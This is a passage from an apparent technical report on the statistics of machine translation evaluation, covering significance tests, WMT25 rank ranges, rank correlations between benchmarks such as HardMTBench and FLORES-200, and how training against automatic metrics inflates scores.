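4. Compare the two sums with what would happen if a coin toss had decided each winner. A very lopsided split gives a small p-value.

Whether a gap is statistically significant can depend on the choice of test. Suppose system A beats system B by 5 points on 18 segments and loses by 40 points on two others. A's average lead is (90 − 80) / 20 = 0.5 points. A wins in only about 68% of bootstrap resamples, and the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.91. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences instead. The 18 small wins share the rank 9.5 and the two big losses share the rank 19.5, so the rank sums are 171 for A and 39 for B. This test finds A significantly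 better, with a p-value of about 0.008.

All three calculations are correct. A scores higher than B on nearly every segment, and the Wilcoxon test detects this. But A's two failures are so bad that the averages don't distinguish the systems. A publisher whose editors will catch the two failures might prefer A, while a hospital with no such check might well prefer B.

### How WMT builds rank ranges and clusters

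For the WMT25 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues ran the Wilcoxon test on the human scores of pairs of systems and called a difference significant when p was below 0.05. They then sorted the systems by average human score and gave each one a range of places. For the system in place i, the rule is:

best place = 1 + (the nearest place above i whose system differs significantly from i)

worst place = (the nearest place below i whose system differs significantly from i) − 1

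If no system above differs significantly, the best place is first, and the same logic applies at the bottom. From English to Chinese, for example, DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. Going up the list, the first system that differs significantly from it is in second place, and going down, the first is in seventh. Its rank range is therefore 3–6. These are the five best entries in two language pairs:

| Place | English to Chinese | Score | Range | English to Italian | Score | Range |
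|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algharb | 88.4 | 1–1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| 2 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 88.2 | 2–4 | GemTrans | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Claude 4 | 86.9 | 2–5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 1–4 |
| 4 | Wenyiil | 86.3 | 2–5 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 78.7 | 1–4 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0 | 3–6 | CommandA-WMT | 75.5 | 5–7 |

Algharb ranked first alone in translation into Chinese with a lead of 0.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT were both part of a four-way tie in translation into Italian, even though Gemini scored 0.7 points higher.

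The sample was too small for the averages to explain the Chinese result. Each system received 396 annotations, two for each segment. Even if all 396 were independent and rounding hid a gap of 0.3, that gap would be significant in a test of averages only if the differences had a standard deviation of about 3 points or less, and human scores vary far more than that. Algharb may have won more segments by small margins and lost fewer by larger ones, as system A did in the example above, or the result may be a false positive.

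Elsewhere in the tables, the rank test results match the averages even less closely. From English to Ukrainian, GPT-4.1 scored 87.9 and was significantly worse than GemTrans at 88.2, but the human translation, at only 87.3, was not significantly worse. From English to Maasai, a Kenyan language that every system handled very badly, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B both averaged 3.0. The test found a significant difference between them but none between DeepSeek-V3 and AyaExpanse-8B, which averaged 6.0. The ranges reflect how consistently a system beat its neighbours, so they are not error bars on its average score.

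Kocmi and colleagues divided each list into as many clusters as possible without letting the ranges in one cluster overlap with those in another. This works well from English to Italian, where 18 entries fall into six clusters. From English to Chinese, 19 entries fall into only three. Algharb is alone at the top, Laniqo is alone at the bottom, and the other 17 form a single cluster because each range overlaps with another further down. Shy-hunyuan-MT, at 88.2, shares that cluster with RuZh, at 75.7, although they are clearly not equally good. Readers can therefore infer little about two particular systems from their being in the same cluster, though a boundary between clusters is still informative.

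### What 171 comparisons do to false positives

Nineteen entries make 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. If all 19 systems were equally good, testing each pair at a threshold of 0.05 would produce 8 or 9 significant differences on average, and roughly nine contests in ten would have at least one. Real contests produce fewer false positives because many systems clearly differ, and only equally good systems can be wrongly declared different. But the risk is concentrated where scores are compressed. Among ten equally good leaders, two or three of the 45 pairs would differ significantly by chance.

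A false positive between neighbouring systems narrows a rank range and can create a cluster boundary. Algharb's first place in translation into Chinese depends on a single comparison with its neighbour, Shy-hunyuan-MT.

*evalci* offers two standard corrections and applies them to every pair, so that nobody can leave out inconvenient comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 171 = 0.0003, the next with 0.05 / 170, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole table below 5%. The more permissive Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to keep false positives to at most 5% of the differences declared significant, on average.

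Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. In the FLORES-200 example, Holm's strictest threshold raises the smallest significant gap from 0.49 to about 0.91 points. Someone who picks the most striking gap from a finished table needs a correction, but someone choosing between two systems named in advance does not, because they make only one comparison.

### Significant gaps that nobody would notice

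With 22,300 segments, a researcher could show that a lead of 0.15 points is probably real, but it would still be tiny. If the judge scores in steps of five, the lead equals one extra step on three segments in a hundred, which few readers would notice. The same average could also come from three failures of 50 points each in a thousand segments, which might matter a great deal. Significance tests don't distinguish between these cases, so the next step is to look at the segments that produce the gap.

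Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, tried to find out how large a metric difference has to be before people agree with it. They used 6,530 pairs of systems, covering 94 languages, that people had already compared. For each gap size on a metric, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and counted how often the metric and the human judges preferred the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives the gap, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, at which a metric agreed with people a given share of the time:

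| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

A one-point gain is therefore much stronger evidence on some metrics than on others. A one-point gain in BLEU predicts human judgments little better than chance, while a one-point gain in CometKiwi matched them more than 90% of the time. By this table, the 0.95 xCOMET points between the first and tenth systems on FLORES-200 into English correspond to about 75% agreement. The average gap between neighbouring systems, about 0.1 points, corresponds to agreement close to chance.

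These thresholds don't depend on the size of the test. For three pairs of systems from the 2023 contest, Kocmi and colleagues drew test sets of increasing size and scored them with CometKiwi. The average gap stayed about the same, though it fluctuated more below 500 segments, while the p-value kept falling. They concluded that researchers should report both the gap and the p-value, since a big enough test will make almost any difference statistically significant.

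But the table is now mainly of historical interest, because almost none of the systems behind it were language models. Agreement was already falling before then. xCOMET-XXL gave the higher score to the system people preferred in 83.9% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 and in 75.3% of those from 2022 and 2023. The newer systems may have been closer in quality, but the texts were also more varied and the human evaluation had changed. It also matters whether the systems are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them.

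The study left out LLM judges because other researchers cannot replicate results from closed models, so it has no threshold for GEMBA-DA. Its companion tool, MT-Thresholds, was meant to add new metrics as they appeared. Setting a threshold for a current judge would require human comparisons of many pairs of current systems, and the leading systems may be so close that people can't rank them reliably either.

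Thresholds from one test set may also not apply to another. Kocmi and colleagues point out that adding difficult segments widens the gaps between scores. A two-point gap on HardMTBench may therefore be no more noticeable to people than a one-point gap on FLORES-200.

### Noise beyond the sample of segments

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a second run produces a different translation. Miller separates this randomness from the variation between segments:

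variance of the average = (variance between segments + average variance between runs) / N

More segments reduce both parts of the variance, but nobody can add sentences to a fixed test set such as FLORES-200. Evaluators can instead translate each segment K times and average the scores, which divides the run-to-run variance by K. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and additional runs can cut it by at most two thirds overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, is a poor substitute because it tests the model in a configuration that its users may not have chosen, and in another of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions.

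Other choices shift a system's scores on many segments at once, and a larger test does nothing about them. If switching to another reasonable prompt or judge typically moves the gap between two systems by t points, the total error is

total error = √(s² / N + t²)

With t = 0.3, s = 8 and 1,012 segments, that is 0.39 points. With 100,000 segments, it is still 0.30.

Li and colleagues ran eight models with and without reasoning on Chinese-to-English translation. Reasoning changed every model's score by more than the average gap between neighbours in the top ten. GPT-5.5 gained 0.35 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.42, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lost 0.81. A leaderboard that lists only model names therefore omits a setting that may affect the score more than the choice between two leading models.

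A new judge can have a similar effect, although many of the changes it makes to scores cancel out. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that checks each translation in several passes. Adding a pass for consistency changed 10.1% of its 26,885 scores but hardly affected the ranking of the systems. A judge that consistently favours one system's style is a greater danger, because its changes don't cancel out. For the automatic ranking at WMT25, two models, Command A and GPT-4.1, used the same ESA-style judging prompt. In about 9,600 of some 370,000 cases, one model placed a translation lower relative to its rivals than any of the other four metrics did, and the other model placed it higher than any of them did. Each model gave the lower placement in almost half of these cases, but that total does not show whether the disagreements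 also cancel out for each system. Li and colleagues used only one judge, so their FLORES-200 results contain no estimate of t.

Human scores also depend on the set-up. In the contrastive ESA experiment, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score ten English-to-Japanese translations of the same 97 segments, with one to four translations on the screen at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Algharb by 0.3 points with one translation on the screen, trailed by 0.8 with two, and led by 0.6 with three. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, so chance could easily explain the changes of order. But the layout clearly affected the level of the scores. All ten averages were 5 to 11 points higher with two translations on the screen than with one, so scores from different layouts are not comparable.

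### Segments from the same document

The formula s / √N assumes that the segments are independent, but sentences from one document share a topic, style and vocabulary, so a system that misunderstands a term may repeat the error throughout the document. In Koehn's data, the Spanish system's BLEU score varied from 21 to 37 across 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when each set of 300 came from all over the collection.

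If each document supplies m segments, and the differences within a document have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent segments. With m = 4, which is typical of the articles in FLORES-200, and ρ = 0.1, its 1,012 sentences are worth 778, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.29. The English fiction at WMT25 is a more serious case, with 85 segments from the first two chapters of a single story. If each chapter counts as a document and ρ is again 0.1, they are worth about 17 independent segments. Longer chapters would hardly help, because two documents can never be worth more than 2 / 0.1 = 20. The 62 English speech segments, each from a different video, don't have this problem.

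Miller measured the effect on three question-answering tests. On one of them, DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error of 0.25 points in the FLORES-200 example were too small by that much, the correct value would be between 0.42 and 0.63 points.

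The remedy is to treat the document as the unit. A bootstrap then draws whole documents instead of single segments, and a permutation test uses one coin toss per document to determine whether to swap the two systems' scores for all its segments. The ordinary Wilcoxon test treats every segment as independent, so its p-values tend to be too small on a test set made up of a few long documents.

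## How is a change in rank order measured?

Researchers who publish a new benchmark often check it against an older one by running the same systems on both and comparing the rankings. They summarise the comparison as a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) examined more than 50 language-model benchmarks and found no standard procedure for such checks, which can lead to invalid conclusions. The choice of systems matters most, because two tests can agree closely on a wide range of systems but poorly on the few best.

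### Changes of place and swapped pairs

Spearman's rho starts from each system's change of place, d, between two rankings of n systems:

rho = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))

In the invented example of an easy and a hard test, system A fell from first to third, B and C each rose one place, and D and E stayed where they were. The squared changes in rank add to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. When systems tie, each gets the average of the places they share, and rho is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.

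Pearson correlation can also compare the scores themselves, but it measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a ceiling effect makes the relationship curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, uses Spearman's rho for this reason.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if both tests prefer the same system and discordant if the two systems swap places. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

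tau = (C − D) / (n · (n − 1) / 2)

In the example, A swaps with B and with C, and the other eight pairs keep their order, so tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, here 0.80. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used it in *To Ship or Not to Ship* to measure how often an automatic metric and human judges prefer the same system. Without ties, tau = 2 × accuracy − 1, so either statistic can be calculated from the other.

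Ties need a correction, because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant and tau could then never reach 1. Tau-b adjusts the denominator, where T₁ is the number of pairs tied only on the first test and T₂ the number tied only on the second:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) · (C + D + T₂))

Tau-b gives no credit when both lists tie the same pair. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates this with six translations, four of which people scored equally. One metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including all the ties, and has a tau-b of 0.78. Another wrongly gives different scores to all six tied pairs and still has a tau-b of 0.77. This is a serious problem for scores of single translations but not for leaderboards, because averages over many segments rarely tie.

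Rho and tau can give different results for the same change in order. Suppose that the first of ten systems falls to last and the others each move up one place. Nine of the 45 pairs swap, so tau is 0.60, and rho is 0.45. Suppose instead that the top three reverse their order, as do the next three and the three after that. Nine pairs swap again and tau is still 0.60, but rho is 0.85, because squaring d makes one long fall count for more than many short moves.

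When very few systems are compared, the possible values of rho are far apart. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three systems, so rho could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Its value of 0.5 for Hausa reflects only one difference, which is that the metrics ranked Claude above GPT-4o and people ranked GPT-4o above Claude.

### Taking uncertainty into account

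None of these statistics depends on the size of the gaps between systems. A swap between systems 0.01 points apart counts as much as one between systems 5 points apart. In Kocmi and Federmann's data, COMET ranked 83.4% of 3,344 system pairs in the same order as the human scores. Among the 1,717 pairs whose human scores differed significantly, the figure was 96.5%. About nine in ten of the disagreements were therefore on pairs whose human scores did not differ significantly.

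Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this. For each pair of systems, a permutation test gives a one-sided p-value, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and 0.5 if the two are level. With p₁ from the human scores and p₂ from the metric,

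soft pairwise accuracy = the average over all pairs of (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

If people find two systems almost level (p₁ = 0.48) and the metric strongly favors the second (p₂ = 1.00), the pair scores 0.48, whereas ordinary accuracy would give it 0. If one p-value is 0 and the other is 1, the pair scores 0 under either method.

Soft accuracy also separates metrics more finely. On the English–German data from WMT22, it gave each of 21 metrics a different score, while ordinary accuracy gave them only 11 different scores. The WMT metrics contest used Spearman's rho until 2013, Pearson correlation from 2014 and pairwise accuracy from 2021. It switched to soft accuracy for ranking systems in 2024 (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*) and used it again in 2025 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation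 Systems*).

Soft accuracy works less well for comparing two test sets of different sizes. Suppose a small test gives weak evidence that system A is better than system B (p = 0.30) and a large one gives strong evidence (p = 0.00). The pair scores only 0.70, although both tests rank A higher, because a larger test produces more extreme p-values.

| Statistic | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
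| Spearman's rho | Squared changes of place | Size and significance of the gaps |
| Kendall's tau, pairwise accuracy | Swapped pairs | The same, and how far any one system moves |
| Tau-b | Swapped pairs, adjusted for ties | The same, and agreement on ties |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Differences in confidence | Size of a gap once it is clearly significant |

All of these measures also give a swap between first and second place the same weight as one between 21st and 22nd, so a buyer who wants the best system needs to look at the top of the list separately.

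### The correlations for HardMTBench

Li and colleagues use Spearman's rho to compare how their 22 entries rank on HardMTBench with how they rank on FLORES-200 and the WMT25 test set. For FLORES-200, they average each system's scores over the two translation directions. For WMT25, they have scores only for English to Chinese. The last row of the table is a new calculation from their published scores.

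| Test compared with HardMTBench | GEMBA-DA | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, average of both directions | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| WMT25, English to Chinese | 0.778 | 0.684 |
| FLORES-200, English to Chinese only | 0.78 | 0.70 |

They conclude that a system's rank on a general test only partly predicts how well it handles specialist text. When all the scores are for English to Chinese, the two general tests, WMT25 and FLORES-200, agree with HardMTBench about equally well. In the first two rows, WMT25 appears to agree with it less than FLORES-200 does, mostly because of the translation direction.

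The paper gives no confidence intervals for these correlations. A standard approximation, due to Fisher, converts rho to

z = ½ · ln((1 + rho) / (1 − rho))

which has a standard error of about √(1.06 / (n − 3)). With 22 systems, the 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.881, and from 0.52 to 0.91 for 0.778.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 22 systems were independent. Eight models appear both with and without reasoning, and the two versions probably share many strengths and weaknesses. Keeping only the reasoning version of each leaves 14 entries. From Chinese to English, rho is 0.90 for these 14 and 0.88 for all 22, so the duplicates hardly affect the correlation itself.

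### The ten best systems

Li and colleagues do not report a correlation for the top entries alone, but their published GEMBA-DA scores are enough to calculate one. The table ranks the ten best Chinese-to-English entries on FLORES-200, then ranks the same ten on HardMTBench. The ranks and the statistics that follow were calculated for this report.

| System | Place on FLORES-200 | Place on HardMTBench | HardMTBench score |
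|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 3 | 90.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 | 91.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 7 | 90.24 |
| Gemma4-31B | 4 | 6 | 90.62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5 | 4 | 90.68 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 6 | 2 | 91.27 |
| Qwen-MT-Plus | 7 | 9 | 89.26 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 8 | 8 | 89.65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, no reasoning | 9 | 5 | 90.66 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, no reasoning | 10 | 10 | 87.82 |

For the top ten entries, the squared changes in rank add up to 62, so rho = 1 − 372/990 = 0.62. Thirteen of the 45 pairs (29%) swap order, which gives a tau of 0.42. Over all 22 entries, rho is 0.88, tau-b is 0.70, and 34 of the 230 untied pairs (15%) swap order.

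Rho falls more steeply from English to Chinese, from 0.78 for all 22 entries to 0.36 for the ten best on FLORES-200, with 17 swaps. The result also depends on which test selects the ten best. If HardMTBench selects them from Chinese to English, rho is 0.47, with 15 swaps. With so few systems, all these values are very uncertain. For the correlation of 0.62, Fisher's approximation gives an interval from about 0 to 0.90.

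### Why weak systems raise the correlation

On FLORES-200 from Chinese to English, a gap of almost two points separates the 14 stronger entries from the other eight. Almost any test can tell a strong system from a weak one, so pairs with one system from each group rarely swap:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the 14 stronger entries | 90 | 25 |
| One stronger and one weaker entry | 112 | 4 |
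| Two of the eight weaker entries | 28 | 5 |

All four swaps in the middle row involve Gemma4-31B without reasoning. The 112 easy comparisons, each between one of the 14 strong systems and one of the eight weak ones, make up almost half of the total and keep the correlation high. If two tests agreed only on which systems were strong and which were weak, and ordered the systems within each group at random, the expected value of rho would still be 0.70.

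The correlation between two tests is lower when the systems compared are close in ability, even if the relationship between the tests is unchanged. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When systems differ widely in size and quality, general ability determines most of their order on any test, but the order of similar systems depends mostly on noise and on what each system is good at, such as legal terms or historical names.

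Translation researchers met the same problem when they compared metrics with human judges. The 2019 WMT metrics report found correlations of around 0.9 over all systems, but much lower ones, sometimes negative, over the best four. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the report's data and found that a few very weak systems could produce most of a high Pearson correlation. When two such outliers were removed from the 22 English–German systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, because it had depended on the low score YiSi-2 gave to one very weak system.

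Outliers can also hide agreement. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one weak system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

One rule for removing outliers divides each system's distance from the median score by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and removes the system if the result exceeds 2.5. On the Chinese-to-English FLORES-200 scores, this rule would remove only the two versions of Gemma4-E2B, and rho would fall from 0.88 to 0.84. Ranks limit the influence of a single outlier, since the last of 22 systems is in 22nd place however bad it is. But a whole group of weaker systems can still raise rho, which is only 0.63 among the 14 stronger systems.

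Correlations over a few systems are also unstable. In the German–English data, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, though the two groups differ by only one system. Mathur and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether metrics were really less accurate for strong systems.

Similar effects appear outside translation. *BenchScope* (2026) compared MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Rho was −0.64 over 188 selected models but about +0.5 over a wide range of model sizes, where larger models generally did better on both. *AI Cartography* (2026) adjusted a large leaderboard for noise. Rho between the original and adjusted rankings was 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, while 64% of the models in the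 bottom 1% stayed there.

A high correlation between translation benchmarks therefore needs the same caution. In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) adapted 200 sentences from the FLORES development set to 27 combinations of language and place, replacing the names of people, places and events with local ones but keeping the sentence structure. They then ranked 32 open models on translating the original and adapted sentences into English. For BLEU, the correlation between the original and adapted rankings was between 0.93 and 0.99 by rho and between 0.80 and 0.92 by tau-b.

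High correlations were to be expected, because the models ranged from 0.6 to 122 billion parameters and at least one could hardly translate at all. Even so, a tau-b of 0.80 means that about 50 of the 496 pairs of models, or one in ten, change order between two sets of nearly identical sentences. The correlations also don't show large changes in individual models. Two models lost more than 8 BLEU points on the adapted text, possibly because they had memorised parts of FLORES, but two models out of 32 have little effect on rho.

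### How much reordering does noise produce?

Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. Charles Spearman described the effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in the systems' scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = 1 − (noise variance / observed variance)

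Reliability depends on the systems as well as on the test. If the differences between two systems' segment scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, as assumed earlier, the noise variance of each system's FLORES-200 score is about 0.03. The 22 Chinese-to-English scores have a variance of 5.2, so their reliability is 0.99. The ten best scores have a variance of 0.18, which lowers the reliability to 0.83.

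HardMTBench has 10,000 segments in each direction, and its reliability for the same ten systems is about 0.99 even if its segment differences vary twice as much. Two tests with the same true order of the ten leaders would then have an observed correlation of about √(0.83 × 0.99) = 0.91. Dividing 0.62 by 0.91 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.68, so on these assumptions sampling noise explains only a small part of the fall from 0.88.

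This correction is exact for Pearson correlation but only approximate for ranks. According to *Measured or Real?* (2026), it also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. Li and colleagues used the same judge on both tests, so a judge biased towards one system's style would favour that system both times and make the rankings look more alike. The correction can also give impossible values when reliability is very low. In one image-recognition data set, it produced correlations above 1 for 70 of 100 classes.

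Researchers with segment scores can estimate reliability directly by splitting a test in half:

1. Divide the segments at random into two halves, keeping each document together.
2. Rank the systems on each half and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the average, r.
4. Estimate the reliability of the full test as 2r / (1 + r), because a full test is less noisy than half of one.

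*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used this procedure, but split the respondents instead of the questions, to find out how well any prediction could match survey answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied it to a question-answering test, to study which questions models answer differently after irrelevant text is added. Noise could shrink a correlation between two models by at most a quarter, so a true value of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise could not be the only explanation.

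The same approach can test whether a new benchmark's ranking shows a difference in ability. The new ranking must differ from the old one by more than the rankings from two random halves of one test differ from each other, after allowing for the halves' smaller size. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removed questions with give-away clues from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining 476 questions had a correlation of 0.915 with the original ranking. Random sets of 476 questions had an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the change in ranking may be due to chance.

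Li and colleagues report no such baseline. According to their ethics statement, the release contains the test set and aggregated system scores but no individual model outputs, so other researchers would have to rerun the systems to calculate one.

The published averages give a rough substitute, assuming that the gaps between the ten leaders on FLORES-200 are the true gaps and that each has a standard error of 0.25 points, as before. Two new tests of the same size would then order six or seven of the 45 pairs differently, on average, and two halves of FLORES-200 would disagree on about nine. The 13 swaps between FLORES-200 and HardMTBench exceed both figures, which suggests that some of the reordering is real. But if changes of prompt or judge raise the standard error to 0.39 points, as in the earlier example, two full-sized tests would disagree on about ten pairs on average, and 13 swaps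 would not be unusual.

Individual swaps can be more convincing than the total, and the best evidence is a pair in which each system leads significantly on one of the two tests. A significant lead requires a gap of about 0.49 points on FLORES-200 and about 0.31 on HardMTBench, if segment differences on HardMTBench have a standard deviation of 16. Only two of the 13 swaps from Chinese to English meet both conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats GPT-5.5 (without reasoning) on FLORES-200 and loses to it on HardMTBench, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does against Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (without reasoning). Neither lead on FLORES-200 would remain significant after Holm's correction for 45 comparisons, which requires about 0.82 points.

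From English to Chinese, three of the 17 swaps qualify, and all three involve Gemma4-31B. It leads GPT-5.5 without reasoning by 0.68 points on FLORES-200 and trails it by 3.57 on HardMTBench. The FLORES-200 lead again does not meet Holm's threshold, so it is uncertain whether Gemma4-31B is better on general text. By this judge's scores, its deficit on specialist text is far too large to be sampling noise.

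## Do automatic metrics and LLM judges order the best systems as people do?

WMT25 ranked systems both by automatic metrics and by human evaluation. Mostly the same systems rank low in both, but the winners usually differ. The automatic ranking put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. In the human ranking, it came first or tied for first in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean.

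### How AutoRank combines five metrics

The automatic ranking is called AutoRank. For most language pairs, Kocmi and colleagues combined two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A), two trained metrics that use the reference (xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24), and CometKiwi-XL, which does not use it. They reversed the sign of MetricX so that a higher score is better on all five. The calculation has five steps:

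1. Average each metric's segment scores, which gives every system one score per metric.
2. Subtract the median of all the systems' scores on that metric.
3. Divide by the distance from the 25th percentile to the best score.
4. Average the results over the five metrics, with equal weights.
5. Stretch these averages onto a scale on which the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

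z = (score − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

A simpler method, min-max scaling, divides by the distance from the worst score to the best, so one very weak system can push the other systems' scaled scores close together. In an invented example, system E often writes in the wrong language. An LLM judge gives it 10 out of 100, but a quality estimation metric with no input for the target language gives it 67.

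| System | LLM judge | Quality estimation | Min-max average | Average of z | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| B | 86 | 71 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| C | 85 | 68 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| D | 84 | 66 | 0.46 | −0.33 | 1.6 |
| E | 10 | 67 | 0.10 | −6.38 | 5.0 |

Under min-max scaling, E's score of 10 widens the judge's range to 80 points, so A's four-point lead over B becomes 0.05. B's one-point lead on the other metric becomes 0.20, so B comes first. AutoRank divides the judge's scores by 6 (90 − 84) instead of 80, so A's four-point lead becomes about 0.67 and A comes first.

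The last step brings the leaders' scores close together again, because it does use the worst system's score. Systems A to D end up between 1.0 and 1.6. This can't change their order, but it makes the distances between AutoRank scores hard to interpret. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++. With a single metric, the last step cancels the earlier ones, so AutoRank is the same as min-max scaling.

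### The automatic winner and the human winner

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 human rankings. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by AutoRank in every row of this table, which gives the human results:

| Direction | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rank range | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 60.6 | 4 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
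| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 2 |
| Czech to German | 87.2 | 4–7 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 2 | 83.4 | 1 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 83.8 | 6–11 |

People still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters, best among the small open systems in ten language pairs. Tencent trained it with reinforcement learning, using scores from xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt run on DeepSeek-V3 as the reward. In this method, the model writes several translations of a text, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the discrepancy.

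The separate scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* support them. These are the results from English to Czech, where people significantly preferred Gemini:

| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ESA) | 87.1 | 88.7 | Gemini |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | Gemini |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | Gemini |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
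| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 5.5 | 6.2 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |

All three trained metrics score Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, although the reward included only a metric related to one of them. Trained metrics learn from largely the same human judgements and tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging several of them protects against those mistakes less than it seems to. They supply three of the five scores in AutoRank.

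### Why optimising for a metric distorts the top

A metric's score for a translation can be written as m = q + e, where q is the translation's quality and e is the metric's error. A system that picks the highest-scoring of several candidates picks partly for quality and partly for errors in its favour. If q and e vary independently and normally between candidates, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, the best of eight candidates gains on average

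gain in score = 1.42 · √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

gain in quality = 1.42 · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With σ_q = 1 and σ_e = 2, the score rises by 3.2 points and the quality by 0.6. The problem is worse for strong systems because their candidates are all good, so σ_q is small and most of the gain in score is error. Training with a metric as the reward applies the same selection pressure many thousands of times.

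An undeserved bonus also distorts rankings most where scores are closest. On FLORES-200 Chinese-to-English translation, an extra 1.5 GEMBA-DA points would have lifted the tenth-ranked of Li and colleagues' 22 entries into first place, but would not have moved the fifteenth up at all, because it trails the fourteenth by almost two points.

A large enough bonus can raise even a weak system to near the top of a metric's ranking. Laniqo, a small system that uses quality estimation to choose among candidate translations, had the second-highest xCOMET score of all the English-to-Czech systems, but people ranked it 17th of the 19 machine systems they judged.

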